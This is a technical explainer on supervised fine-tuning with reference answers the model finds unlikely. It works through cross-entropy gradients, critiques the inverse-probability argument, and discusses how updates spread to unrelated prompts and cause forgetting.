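# Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model finds unlikely: gradients and effects on other abilities

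## Supervised fine-tuning and answers the model finds unlikely

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model to reproduce a fixed reference answer to each prompt. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, or to specialize an assistant in mathematics, coding or medicine. It is cheap and simple, but a well-known side effect is that the specialized model often scores worse than the original on tasks the training data did not cover. Many researchers attribute this decline to the parts of the reference answers that the original model was least likely to write.

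### How training scores an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It predicts each token from all the tokens before it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after pretraining, Lambert (2026) therefore writes the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

In this example, the prompt is "What do footballers kick?" and the reference answer is "A truncated icosahedron", the geometric name for the shape of a classic football. The example is adapted from *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The numbers used with it here are invented, and each word counts as one token.

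After "A", the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that only four tokens matter and that their logits are 8 for "ball", 6 for "football", 3 for "round" and 0 for "truncated". The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w. The model assigns a probability of about 0.875 to "ball", 0.118 to "football", 0.006 to "round" and 0.0003 to "truncated". The target token, meaning the next token of the reference answer, is "truncated".

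Cross-entropy loss measures that mismatch. In general, it compares a correct distribution q with a predicted distribution p, as −Σ q(v) log p(v). In SFT, the correct distribution puts all its weight on the target token, so the loss reduces to −log p(target) (lecture slides, Vassar College, 2025). With natural logarithms, the loss on "truncated" is 8.13. If the reference answer had continued with "ball", the loss would have been 0.13. Training sums or averages this loss over the answer's tokens and normally leaves out the prompt's tokens.

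In teacher forcing, the model always receives the correct preceding tokens instead of its own guesses. It therefore predicts the third word after "A truncated", even though it would almost never have produced that phrase. Given the phrase, "icosahedron" may be the obvious continuation, and at a probability of 0.6 its loss would be only 0.51. Nearly all the loss on an answer that is unlikely as a whole can therefore come from one or two tokens. A known drawback of teacher forcing, which Lambert discusses under the name exposure bias, is that the model trains on openings someone else wrote but has to continue its own when in use.

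A target can have a low probability because the model is confident of a different token or because the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Entropy, −Σ p(v) log p(v), distinguishes these cases by measuring how spread out the predictions are. In the football example it is 0.40, against a maximum of 1.39 for four tokens, because the model is confident of "ball". If the next word in a story is the hero's name and a thousand names are equally probable, the target also has a tiny probability, 0.001, but the entropy is 6.9. Diao and colleagues use the term "confident conflict" for cases like the football example, where the target is unlikely and the model is confident of a different token.

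The last definition is KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v))

The order of the two distributions matters because KL divergence averages over the first one, P. Forward KL puts the reference distribution first and penalises the model for giving little probability to outputs that are likely under the reference. Cross-entropy equals forward KL plus the entropy of the reference. Training cannot change that entropy, so minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising forward KL, as Lambert shows. Reverse KL puts the model first and penalises it for giving probability to outputs that are unlikely under the reference. For the word after "A", forward KL is 8.13, while reverse KL is infinite because the model gives "ball" a high probability and the one-word reference gives it none. Researchers also use KL divergence to measure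 how far fine-tuning has moved a model from where it started.

### Where unlikely answers come from

On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, as in most reinforcement learning on language models. Off-policy data are answers from any other source, such as human writers or another model. Some authors use "on-policy" more loosely to include samples from a slightly earlier version of the same model.

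When a model samples from its own distribution, it draws an unlikely token only as often as that token's probability implies. The football model would write "truncated" about three times in ten thousand. Its average loss on its own samples at that position equals its entropy, 0.40, while its loss on "truncated" in the outside answer is 8.13. When Diao and colleagues plotted probability against entropy for real data, the tokens of on-policy answers had either high probability or high entropy. The SFT data also contained a large cluster of confident conflicts, which are tokens with low probability and low entropy.

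The most common reason a token is unlikely may be that the question allows many correct answers and the dataset holds only one wording. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the model Gemini-3-Pro compare several answers to the same question and label each token as core if it carried the reasoning, or trivial if other wording would have worked as well. They then measured the tokens' probabilities under the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base. Core tokens clustered at high probability, while most low-probability tokens were trivial. A statistical test confirmed that the two groups differ, but a particular unlikely token may still be core, and the labels rest on one model's judgement. In *TMS*, a paper on training with a model's own earlier outputs, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a correct answer may also take different intermediate steps from the single reference.

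Unlikely answers also come from stronger teacher models. Diao and colleagues trained models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics answers written by a 235-billion-parameter model. This arrangement is common, and the student has to reproduce steps it might not have taken. An answer may also contain a fact that pretraining never supplied, in which case the developer wants the model to learn the unlikely token. Or the token may be an error. Long worked solutions contain mistakes, and a good model rightly gives them low probability. A developer cannot tell from the probability alone whether an unlikely token reflects a new fact, an error or a matter of taste.

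The same instruction can yield likely or unlikely training data, depending on whose answer the developer picks. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected several existing answers to each instruction and ranked them by their probability under the base model, the pretrained model before fine-tuning. They trained on the top-ranked answers and, for comparison, on the bottom-ranked ones.

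The probability a model assigns to target answers still depends heavily on their subject matter. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the average probability that base models assigned to the target tokens in each training set before fine-tuning. On worked mathematics solutions, four models averaged between 0.76 and 0.81. On medical reasoning, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.59. On text-art puzzles, which use ordinary characters to draw large letters, three models averaged 0.01 and the fourth 0.07. Li and colleagues treat these averages as a rough measure of how much relevant text the pretraining data contained. For instance, about a quarter of Llama 3's pretraining tokens concerned mathematics.

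An average does not show how token probabilities are spread. With a mean of 0.8, anywhere from none to 22% of the target tokens could have a probability below 0.1. With a mean of 0.01, as on the text-art puzzles, at least about 90% of them must. "Training on unlikely tokens" therefore describes a minority of the tokens in a mathematics dataset and nearly all of them in a text-art dataset, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

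### Forgetting and how researchers score it

Forgetting, in this literature, is a fall after fine-tuning in scores on abilities that the training data did not target. Retention is how much of those abilities the model keeps. Researchers run a set of held-out tests before and after training and compare. Khan and colleagues count only the losses:

F = (1/n) Σ min(score after − score before, 0)

The sum runs over the n held-out tests, and a more negative F means more forgetting. Other researchers take the plain average change, which lets a gain on one test offset a loss on another. For example, after SFT on mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in Diao and colleagues' experiments fell from 84.1 to 76.9 on MMLU (general knowledge) and from 78.3 to 74.2 on IFEval (following checkable instructions), but rose from 91.9 to 93.8 on CLUEWSC (pronoun reference in Chinese). The plain average is a fall of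 3.1 points, while the losses-only score is −3.8. Counting only losses also biases F downward, because random variation between two test runs can push it below zero but never above.

That forgetting happens is not in much doubt. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with their parents, which came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. Eight of the fine-tuned models specialise in mathematics and eight in coding, and all sixteen are popular public releases. The team trained the other three itself to estimate the nutritional content of meals. The specialists learned their trade: accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 11.3% to 56.0%. Scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average, over these eleven measurements:

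| Fine-tuned for | Test | What earns the score | Parent | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics | MathIF | Obeying format rules while solving problems | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| Mathematics | MGSM | Writing the word for "answer" in the right language | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Coding | IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 75.0 | 45.1 |
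| Coding | LiveCodeBenchIF | Including exactly three comment lines | 31.5 | 19.1 |
| Coding | SQuAD2.0 | English reading comprehension | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Coding | FQuAD2.0 | French reading comprehension | 81.0 | 66.2 |
| Coding | CoQA | Answering questions within a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Coding | ACPBench | Reasoning about actions and plans | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | NutriBench-Non-English | Answering in the language of the query | 77.3 | 1.9 |
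| Nutrition | NutriBench-Non-Food | Recognising that the input is not food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

The average drop is 33.2 points, but without the two nutrition rows, which fall by about 75 points each, it is about 24. Many of the rows score whether the model follows a format or stays in the right language. MGSM, for example, is normally a test of grade-school arithmetic in ten languages, but here a model passes if it uses the right word for "answer", even if its arithmetic is wrong. So part of the average drop reflects changes in how the models respond, and a model may well retain an ability that its new habits hide. Changes in format are a less convincing explanation for the coding models' losses in reading comprehension and conversation, because another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, graded the answers on those three tests for correctness. Scores on them fell by 15 to 34 points.

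Tang and colleagues did not measure how probable the training answers were under the parent models, so their results show the damage but not its cause. For example, the nutrition models were trained for ten passes over 40,000 English meal descriptions, and afterwards they tended to treat any input as a meal. Repeating a single task for that long could cause this behaviour even if the parent model had found every target token fairly probable.

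### The claim in three links

The explanation that unlikely tokens are the cause has several steps and depends on the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The training algorithm uses the gradient to adjust the parameters.

1. Unlikely target tokens produce large gradients.
2. Large gradients change the model widely, including its behaviour on prompts unrelated to the training example.
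3. Those wide changes destroy abilities that the training data did not target.

Researchers often present unlikely answers, large gradients, broad changes to the model and lost abilities as one chain of cause and effect. Diao and colleagues write that a confident conflict induces a very large gradient and that the resulting updates "can overwrite general representations in the base model". Khan and colleagues link large gradients to "non-local updates that can interfere with features supporting unrelated capabilities". Both describe what can happen, and neither a large gradient nor a broad change is itself a loss of ability. A large gradient might change little beyond the answer to one prompt, and a model's wording might shift on thousands of unrelated prompts without making any test answer wrong.

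Each link therefore needs its own evidence. Algebra and direct measurement can establish how large the gradients are. Showing that the changes are widespread requires comparing the model's outputs on unrelated prompts before and after an update. Testing the link to lost abilities requires test scores from training runs that differ, as far as possible, only in their unlikely tokens.

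## How large the gradient is when the target token is unlikely

The first link in the claim, that unlikely target tokens produce large gradients, is mostly a matter of algebra. In terms of logits, the loss on one target token y is

L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σ exp(z(w))

The gradient lists the slope of this loss for each logit in turn. For any token v, the second term contributes exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), which is the softmax probability p(v). The first term contributes −1 for the target and nothing for the other tokens. So the slope is

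- p(y) − 1 for the target token
- p(v) for every other token v

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the model's probability vector p minus the one-hot target vector, which has a 1 for the target token y and 0 everywhere else. Training moves the logits against this gradient, so it raises the target's logit in proportion to the error, 1 − p(y), and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

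Suppose that, in the football example, training could move the four logits directly and took one step of size 1:

| Token | Logit before | Gradient | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 8 | 0.875 | 7.125 | 0.875 | 0.765 |
| football | 6 | 0.118 | 5.882 | 0.118 | 0.221 |
| round | 3 | 0.006 | 2.994 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| truncated (target) | 0 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 |

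The target's probability grows almost sixfold but is still tiny. Nearly all the probability that "ball" loses goes to "football", even though training lowered that logit too. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on combining SFT with reinforcement learning, describes the SFT gradient as raising the target's probability and lowering that of every other token, which makes the model more certain. That description fits the logits, but it doesn't fit the probabilities as long as one rival token remains highly probable. Here two of the three rivals gain probability, and entropy rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The paper's training curves are consistent with this example, since the entropy of the base models rose briefly at the start of SFT before it fell.

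### The loss has no upper limit, but the gradient does

The length of the gradient measures how hard one target token pushes on the logits. Its square is

(1 − p(y))² + Σ p(v)²

where the sum runs over the tokens other than the target. Those tokens share a total probability of 1 − p(y). Their squares add up to the most, (1 − p(y))², when a single rival holds all of it. They add up to the least when all the rivals hold equal shares, and with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens that minimum is close to zero. For a vocabulary of V tokens, this gives

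(1 − p(y)) · √(1 + 1/(V − 1)) ≤ length ≤ (1 − p(y)) · √2

In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved both bounds for reinforcement learning, where the same expression is multiplied by a score for the sampled answer. Since 1 − p(y) is at most 1, no target token can produce a logit gradient longer than √2 (about 1.41), however unlikely it is.

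| Probability of the target | Loss | Shortest gradient (rest spread thinly) | Longest gradient (one rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

When the target token's probability falls from 0.05 to 0.001, the loss more than doubles, but the gradient grows by only about 5%. At a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8 and the gradient is only another 0.1% larger. The loss is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gradient once the target is unlikely.

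The loss can grow without limit even though its gradient is limited. A lemma in *DV-Lens* (2026), a paper on how language models organise their parameters, states that a change in the logits alters the loss by at most twice the largest change in any single logit. Reducing the loss on "truncated" from 8.13 to 0.69, which is a probability of one half, therefore requires at least one logit to move by at least 3.7. Less likely targets require a larger total change in the logits, but the individual training steps are hardly any larger.

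All of this concerns the gradient with respect to the logits. A limit on that gradient does not by itself limit the change in the weights, because the gradient passes back through many layers that can enlarge or shrink it.

### Large compared with the other tokens

What makes the gradient of an unlikely token "large" is the smallness of the others. Suppose that a reference answer has 100 tokens, of which the model gives 90 a probability of 0.98 and ten a probability of 0.05. The errors 1 − p(y) add up as follows:

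- 90 likely tokens: 90 × 0.02 = 1.8
- 10 unlikely tokens: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

The ten unlikely tokens account for 9.5 of the summed error of 11.3, or about 84%. Each contributes between 47 and 48 times as much error as a likely token. If we add up gradient lengths instead of errors, the ten tokens' share is between 79% and 88%, depending on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens at each position. Averaging the loss over the answer divides all the errors and gradients by 100, so the shares stay the same. Lowering the ten tokens' probability from 0.05 to 0.001 raises their share of the error only to 85%.

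These shares are calculated by adding up the sizes of the tokens' gradients, which ignores their directions. Gradients from different tokens can point in the same direction in the network's weights and reinforce each other, or point in opposite directions and cancel. Ninety small gradients that point in the same direction could therefore affect the weights more than their 16% share suggests.

Nor does a small gradient mean that a token is unimportant. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ran into this when they tried to trace a model's answers back to the training documents responsible. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts and compared gradients to find the document that had taught each one. After training, the model predicted the telling tokens confidently, so their cross-entropy gradients had almost vanished and unrelated tokens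 drowned them out. Yu and colleagues split the cross-entropy gradient into two factors:

gradient of the loss = (1 − p(y)) × gradient of the negative log-odds

The gradient of log p(y) is 1 − p(y) times the gradient of the target's log-odds, log(p(y) / (1 − p(y))), which compare the target with all other tokens combined. With respect to the logits, the second factor always has a length between about 1 and √2, so nearly all the variation in the gradient's size comes from the first. When Yu and colleagues dropped the first factor, one source document rose from 582nd to first among 1,000. Weighting unlikely tokens more heavily, as training does, can therefore hide the tokens that carry the content.

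How much unlikely tokens dominate the gradient also depends on the dataset. The average error is 1 minus the average probability of the target tokens. The averages that Li and colleagues measured in *Beyond Log Likelihood* give an error of about 0.2 on mathematics and at least 0.93 on text-art puzzles. On the puzzles, almost every token has an error near the maximum of 1, about five times the mathematics average, so no small group of tokens dominates as it can in mathematics.

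### Confident conflicts and uncertain positions

Diao and colleagues argue that the very large gradients come from confident conflicts rather than low probability alone. At positions where the model is uncertain, they write, "the gradients are smaller and updates are gentler". We can check this directly using the formula for the gradient's length.

Two positions can have very different entropies even when the target has the same probability at both, say 0.001. In a confident conflict where one rival has 0.99 and another token has the remaining 0.009, the entropy is about 0.06 and the logit gradient has length 1.41. If 1,000 other tokens instead share the remaining 0.999 equally, the entropy is about 6.9 and the length is 1.00. For a given target probability, entropy can change the length of the logit gradient by at most a factor of √2. Diao and colleagues are therefore right that the gradient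 is larger in a confident conflict, but they overstate the difference by calling one gradient "very large" and the other "smaller". If confident conflicts do much more harm than other unlikely tokens, the size of the logit gradient doesn't explain why.

The two gradients differ more in which logits they move. In the conflict, training pushes down the rival that the model confidently predicted almost as hard as it pushes up the target. At the uncertain position, it pushes the target up just as hard but pushes each of the thousand rivals down only a thousandth as much, so it mainly promotes the target.

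They also differ in how far the target is from being the most likely token. In the conflict, the logit gap to the leading rival is log(0.99 / 0.001), or about 6.9. At the uncertain position the gap is almost zero, so one small step makes the target the most likely token. Diao and colleagues give this as their reason for expecting substantial updates, and it would be a good reason if training stopped as soon as the target became the most likely token.

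Cross-entropy keeps pushing the target's probability up after the target overtakes the favourite. To reach a probability of one half, the target has to match all its rivals combined. The odds against it start at 999 to 1 in both the confident conflict and the uncertain position, a gap of 6.9 on the log scale. If the logits could move freely in small steps, and one rival held the whole 0.999 in the conflict, the target's logit would rise by about 3.5 while the rival's fell by about 3.5. At the uncertain position, the target's logit would have to rise by nearly the full 6.9, because lowering a thousand rivals slightly achieves very little. The target would therefore reach one half in about half as many steps in the conflict, with less total movement of the logits. So the target has further to go in a confident conflict to overtake the favourite, but not to reach a given probability, which can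 even take less movement.

A better reason why uncertain positions might do less harm is that their gradients can cancel. Averaged over many examples with the same context, the logit gradient is p − q, where q is how often each token is the target. In the earlier example of a hero's name with a thousand equally probable candidates, each story produces a gradient with a length of about 1, but the average is close to zero if the stories use the names about as often as the model expects. If a dataset always answers "truncated" where the model expects "ball", the gradients don't cancel. Gradients at uncertain positions cancel less in a small dataset that the model sees many times, since the model can then learn which name goes with which story.

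The same identity applies to on-policy data. If the football model trained on its own unselected samples, it would usually draw "ball", with a gradient length of 0.17, and rarely draw "truncated", with a length of 1.33. Weighted by the words' probabilities, the gradients of all four words sum to exactly zero. A single on-policy token can have as large a gradient as any token in an outside answer, but training on these samples doesn't push the model in any consistent direction unless someone selects or rewards some of them.

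### The argument from inverse probability

A widely repeated argument reaches a much more dramatic conclusion about size. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, set out to explain why SFT often generalises less well than reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the model samples answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward. The resulting update is called a policy gradient, after the field's name for the model's distribution over outputs, the policy π:

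average over y drawn from π of: reward(y) × ∇ log π(y)

Here ∇ stands for the gradient. SFT draws nothing from the model. It takes the reference answer y* and follows ∇ log π(y*). Wu and colleagues rewrite this as a sum over every possible answer, with an indicator that is 1 for the reference answer and 0 for any other, and then multiply and divide each term by π(y). The sum becomes an average over the model's own samples:

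average over y drawn from π of: (1 / π(y)) × [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] × ∇ log π(y)

In this form, SFT looks like reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference exactly, a reward of 0 otherwise, and an extra weight of 1/π(y). The weight is very large when the reference answer has a very low probability under the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gradient then becomes "excessively large" and training becomes unstable.

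The rewriting is correct, but it does not support the conclusion about size. The model draws "truncated" about once in 3,405 attempts. Each success is weighted by 3,405 and each failure by zero, so the average is one ordinary gradient of length 1.33. The weight exactly cancels the probability of drawing the reference, whatever that probability is.

Wu and colleagues first state their argument for whole answers, where the inverse-probability weight differs even more from the size of the gradient. The 100-token answer with 90 tokens at probability 0.98 and ten at 0.05 has a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, so its weight is about 60 trillion. But its gradient is the sum of 100 token gradients, whose lengths, measured with respect to the logits, add up to at most 16. If the weight set the size of the update, SFT would fail on almost any text of ordinary length.

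In an appendix, Wu and colleagues put the argument in a second form, without any sampling. The gradient of log p is 1/p times the gradient of p, so cross-entropy seems to amplify updates for unlikely tokens by 1/p. Here too the other factor compensates, as the step-by-step derivation by Yang and colleagues makes plain. The slope of p(y) in the target's own logit is p(y)(1 − p(y)), which shrinks as fast as 1/p(y) grows:

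| Probability of the target | Weight 1/p | Slope of p in the target's logit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.0196 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |

SFT reads the target from the dataset, so it avoids the instability that would arise if training sampled answers from the model and learned only from those that matched the reference. With sampling, nearly every answer would contribute nothing to the gradient, and a rare one would contribute thousands or trillions of times the normal amount. The variance of such an estimate grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the reference.

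Li, He and colleagues (2026) make the same correction in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. They derive the identity again and note that the sampling probability cancels the factor 1/p in expectation, so the factor does not make the cross-entropy gradient in the logits unbounded. They add that the interpretation of SFT in terms of rewards is not unique, since subtracting a constant from every token's reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. For example, *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), a paper on next-token prediction, describes the implicit reward of cross-entropy as 1/p for the correct token and 0 for all others, but a reward of 1/p − 1 for the correct token and −1 for all others gives the same average gradient. The zero reward for incorrect tokens therefore depends on which constant is chosen, so it is not a good explanation of how a trained model behaves.

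Other papers have adopted the original account. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation, and *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting "pathological scaling". *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also keeps the framework of importance weights, but criticises Wu and colleagues' remedy because the model drifts further from its reference distribution as training goes on.

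*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar comparison with reinforcement learning but places the fault in reinforcement learning instead of SFT. In their analysis, the model's chance of finding a correct answer scales the positive signal in reinforcement learning, so the signal approaches zero on hard questions. SFT replaces that chance with an explicit weight of 1 for every reference answer, because the dataset always supplies a correct one. Wen and colleagues therefore consider reinforcement learning too weak on unlikely answers, while Wu and colleagues consider SFT too strong on them. We cannot tell which description is right from the ratio between the two methods.

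The remedies also differ. Wen and colleagues sample two answers to each question and multiply the SFT loss by the share that were wrong, which gives the most weight to questions the model fails. Wu and colleagues' method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which gives the least weight to tokens the model finds unlikely. Both weights can be high at once, since a model can fail a question while finding most of the reference answer's tokens likely. Still, one can evidently compare SFT with reinforcement learning without concluding that unlikely targets should count for less.

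### What remains of the argument

The argument correctly identifies a difference in relative weighting. Under ordinary SFT, the gradient on the target's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the target. Under Dynamic Fine-Tuning the magnitude is p(1 − p), which Li and colleagues also obtain for a loss of −p in place of −log p. The SFT gradient is therefore largest when p is near 0, while the Dynamic Fine-Tuning gradient peaks at p = 1/2 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

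In the 100-token answer, the ninety likely tokens now contribute 90 × 0.98 × 0.02, or 1.76, and the ten unlikely ones 10 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.48. The unlikely tokens' share drops from 84% to 21%, and the total drops from 11.3 to 2.2. The drop in the total matters less than the change in share, because Wu and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. This largely undoes a uniform shrinking of all gradients but preserves the new balance between tokens.

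The expression p(1 − p) is the probability that the model would write the token itself, multiplied by the size of the gradient on the token's logit when it does. Dynamic Fine-Tuning therefore weights the tokens of an outside answer roughly as if the model had produced them on its own. Apart from the score for the answer, reinforcement learning gives an unlikely token as large a gradient as supervised fine-tuning does, but only when the model samples that token, which happens much less often. This difference in frequency remains after 1/p cancels, and it is the part of Wu and colleagues' comparison that could help explain why the two methods behave differently.

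Taken literally, however, the derivation implies multiplying the loss on a whole answer by the probability of that answer. Wu and colleagues tried this and found the weights so small that the model hardly learned anything, as a factor of 10⁻¹⁴ would suggest. They instead obtained their gains on mathematics by weighting each token separately, a change they had introduced for numerical stability.

A drawback of Dynamic Fine-Tuning's token weights is that they reduce the gradient on a token with probability 0.001 by a factor of 1,000, whether the token is an error, a choice of wording or a fact that is new to the model. In Wu and colleagues' own test on factual questions, the method did worse than ordinary SFT.

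## How one update can change answers to unrelated prompts

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step that makes "truncated" more likely after "What do footballers kick? A" also changes weights that help produce answers about French history or Python code. The size of the step only partly determines whether those answers change noticeably.

### From the logit error to another prompt

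Let x stand for everything the model has read before the target token y, here the question and the word "A". Each weight in the model affects each logit at some rate. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of those rates, with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

J(x)ᵀ · G(x, y)

where G(x, y) is the logit gradient, meaning the model's probabilities minus the one-hot target. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −η times this gradient, where η is the learning rate.

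Suppose that the model then reads a different text, x′. Multiplying the weight change by the rates in J(x′) gives the change in the logits there. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, convert that into a change in log-probabilities and write it as a product of three factors:

change in log p on x′ ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

- G(x, y) is the error on the training token. It is large when the target is unlikely.
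- K(x′, x) = J(x′) J(x)ᵀ is the overlap between the two prompts' gradients. It has one entry for every pair of tokens, which gives the effect of pushing one token's logit on x on another token's logit on x′. An entry is zero if the two logits depend on different weights, or if their effects on shared weights cancel.
- A(x′) subtracts the average logit change on x′, weighted by the model's current probabilities there. Raising every logit by the same amount changes no probability, and A removes that part.

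The formula is a first-order approximation, so it leaves out terms that grow with η². If the training answer has several tokens, each contributes a product of this form, and these contributions can reinforce or cancel each other.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, illustrates the formula with a network that classifies handwritten digits. One deliberately large step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but hardly changed it for an image of a 0. The training error G was the same in both cases, and Ren attributes the difference to K.

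### A worked example with two prompts

We can work through the formula by hand if training adjusts only the model's last layer. That layer computes each token's logit as the inner product of that token's weight vector and a hidden state h, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The overlap K then reduces to a single number, k = h(x′) · h(x), which is the same for every token.

Let x be the football prompt, with the same four tokens as before, and let x′ be "What does a seal balance on its nose? A". On x′ the model gives "ball" a probability of 0.6, "football" 0.3, "round" 0.1 and "truncated" practically nothing. Suppose k is 0.8, the learning rate is 0.1, and the training target on x is "truncated". The error for "ball" on x is 0.875. The average error, weighted by the probabilities on x′, is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.118 + 0.1 × 0.006 = 0.561. Subtracting this average from the error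 for "ball" leaves 0.314. Multiplying by −0.1 × 0.8 shows that the log-probability of "ball" on the seal prompt changes by −0.025.

| Training target on x | Length of G | Overlap k | Change in log p("ball") on x′ | p("ball") on x′ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truncated | 1.33 | 0.8 | −0.025 | 0.585 |
| truncated | 1.33 | 0.05 | −0.0016 | 0.599 |
| ball | 0.17 | 0.8 | +0.0069 | 0.604 |
| ball | 0.17 | 0.05 | +0.0004 | 0.600 |

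The logit gradient for the unlikely token "truncated" is nearly eight times as long as the one for the likelier token "ball". Yet training on "ball" with an overlap of 0.8 changes the model's output on the seal prompt more than four times as much as training on "truncated" with an overlap of 0.05. Gradient size alone therefore doesn't predict how much an update will affect other prompts, or whether the effect will be good or bad.

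An update may barely change another answer even when the error and the overlap are both large. If the vocabulary also contained "Paris" and x′ were a question about the capital of France, the football update would change the logits of "ball" and "truncated" on that question too. But the model gives those tokens almost no probability there, so "Paris" would stay about as likely as before. In this simple model, an update harms an answer only if it lowers the logits of tokens in the answer or raises those of plausible alternatives.

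This kind of spillover may also explain some false answers. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to a different question.

### How influence spreads beyond shared tokens

Real fine-tuning usually changes every layer, which gives an update a second route. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, approximate the effect on another prompt's answer y′ as

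change in log p(y′ | x′) ≈ η (g′ · g)(h′ · h) + η (Wᵀg′ · Wᵀg) S

Here g is the logit error with its sign reversed, so it points in the direction training pushes, and g′ is the same quantity for y′ on x′. W is the last layer's matrix of token vectors. S is the sum of the similarities between the two prompts' hidden states over the earlier layers, plus the number of tokens the two texts share.

The first term is the direct route in the football example and requires errors on the same tokens. The second term multiplies the errors by W before comparing them, which turns each error into a combination of token vectors. An update that lowers the probability of "ball" can therefore affect the French "ballon" if the two words have similar vectors. Ren and colleagues tested this by using the formula to match English test questions with their translations into four other languages. Adding the second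 term to the first raised accuracy from 0.445 to 0.600 on grade-school mathematics questions and from 0.488 to 0.625 on general-knowledge questions. So updates can spread through meaning as well as shared wording, although the matching task shows only that the formula detects related content and doesn't measure damage to unrelated abilities.

Ren and colleagues note that hidden states usually have positive inner products, so whether an update helps or harms another answer depends heavily on the direction of the errors. *Collaborative Parameter Learning (2026)* gives evidence that direction matters in practice. The experiment trained a model on facts it had gotten wrong, then checked whether it forgot facts it had previously answered correctly. Among known facts whose gradients opposed those of the new facts, forgetting was concentrated in the third with the strongest opposition. The comparison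 used whole gradients, which combine K and G, so it doesn't show which of the two made the opposition strong.

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways in which opposing updates can cause forgetting. One is a collision, in which one or a few updates strongly push down a token that other prompts rely on. They detect this risk with the target token's "energy", the squared length of its logit gradient. If the energy exceeds 1 + δ, some other token must have a probability above δ. The energy of "truncated" is 1.78, so another token must have a probability of about 0.78 or more, and "ball" has 0.875. An equally unlikely target has an energy of about 1 where the model is uncertain, which does not imply that any other token is likely. This gives a reason to expect more interference from unlikely targets when the model is confident in another token than when it is uncertain.

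In erosion, by contrast, many weak conflicts add up over training because they push in the same direction, so no single gradient has to be large. For example, a dataset that always answers in one format could erode the model's use of other formats, even if the model assigns a high probability to nearly every token in the dataset.

### How far a first-order formula reaches

The formula describes one small step, but forgetting usually happens over many. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how far a first-order model of this general kind can be extended. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For each of 64 facts the model should keep, they tracked the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely alternative.

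At the standard learning rate, the first-order model predicted the effects of small weight changes very well, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But all five forecasts of forgetting that Su and Zhang registered in advance failed on new data. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a single fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest they had validated the model on. During a real run, the errors and overlaps change as the weights move. In a later analysis, forgetting exceeded a bound based on the first-order model only for facts whose sensitivity to updates changed enough during a reference run that the change could move the gap between the correct answer and its rival by at least the gap's smallest distance from a boundary in that run. The boundary is just above zero, where the rival is about to overtake the correct answer.

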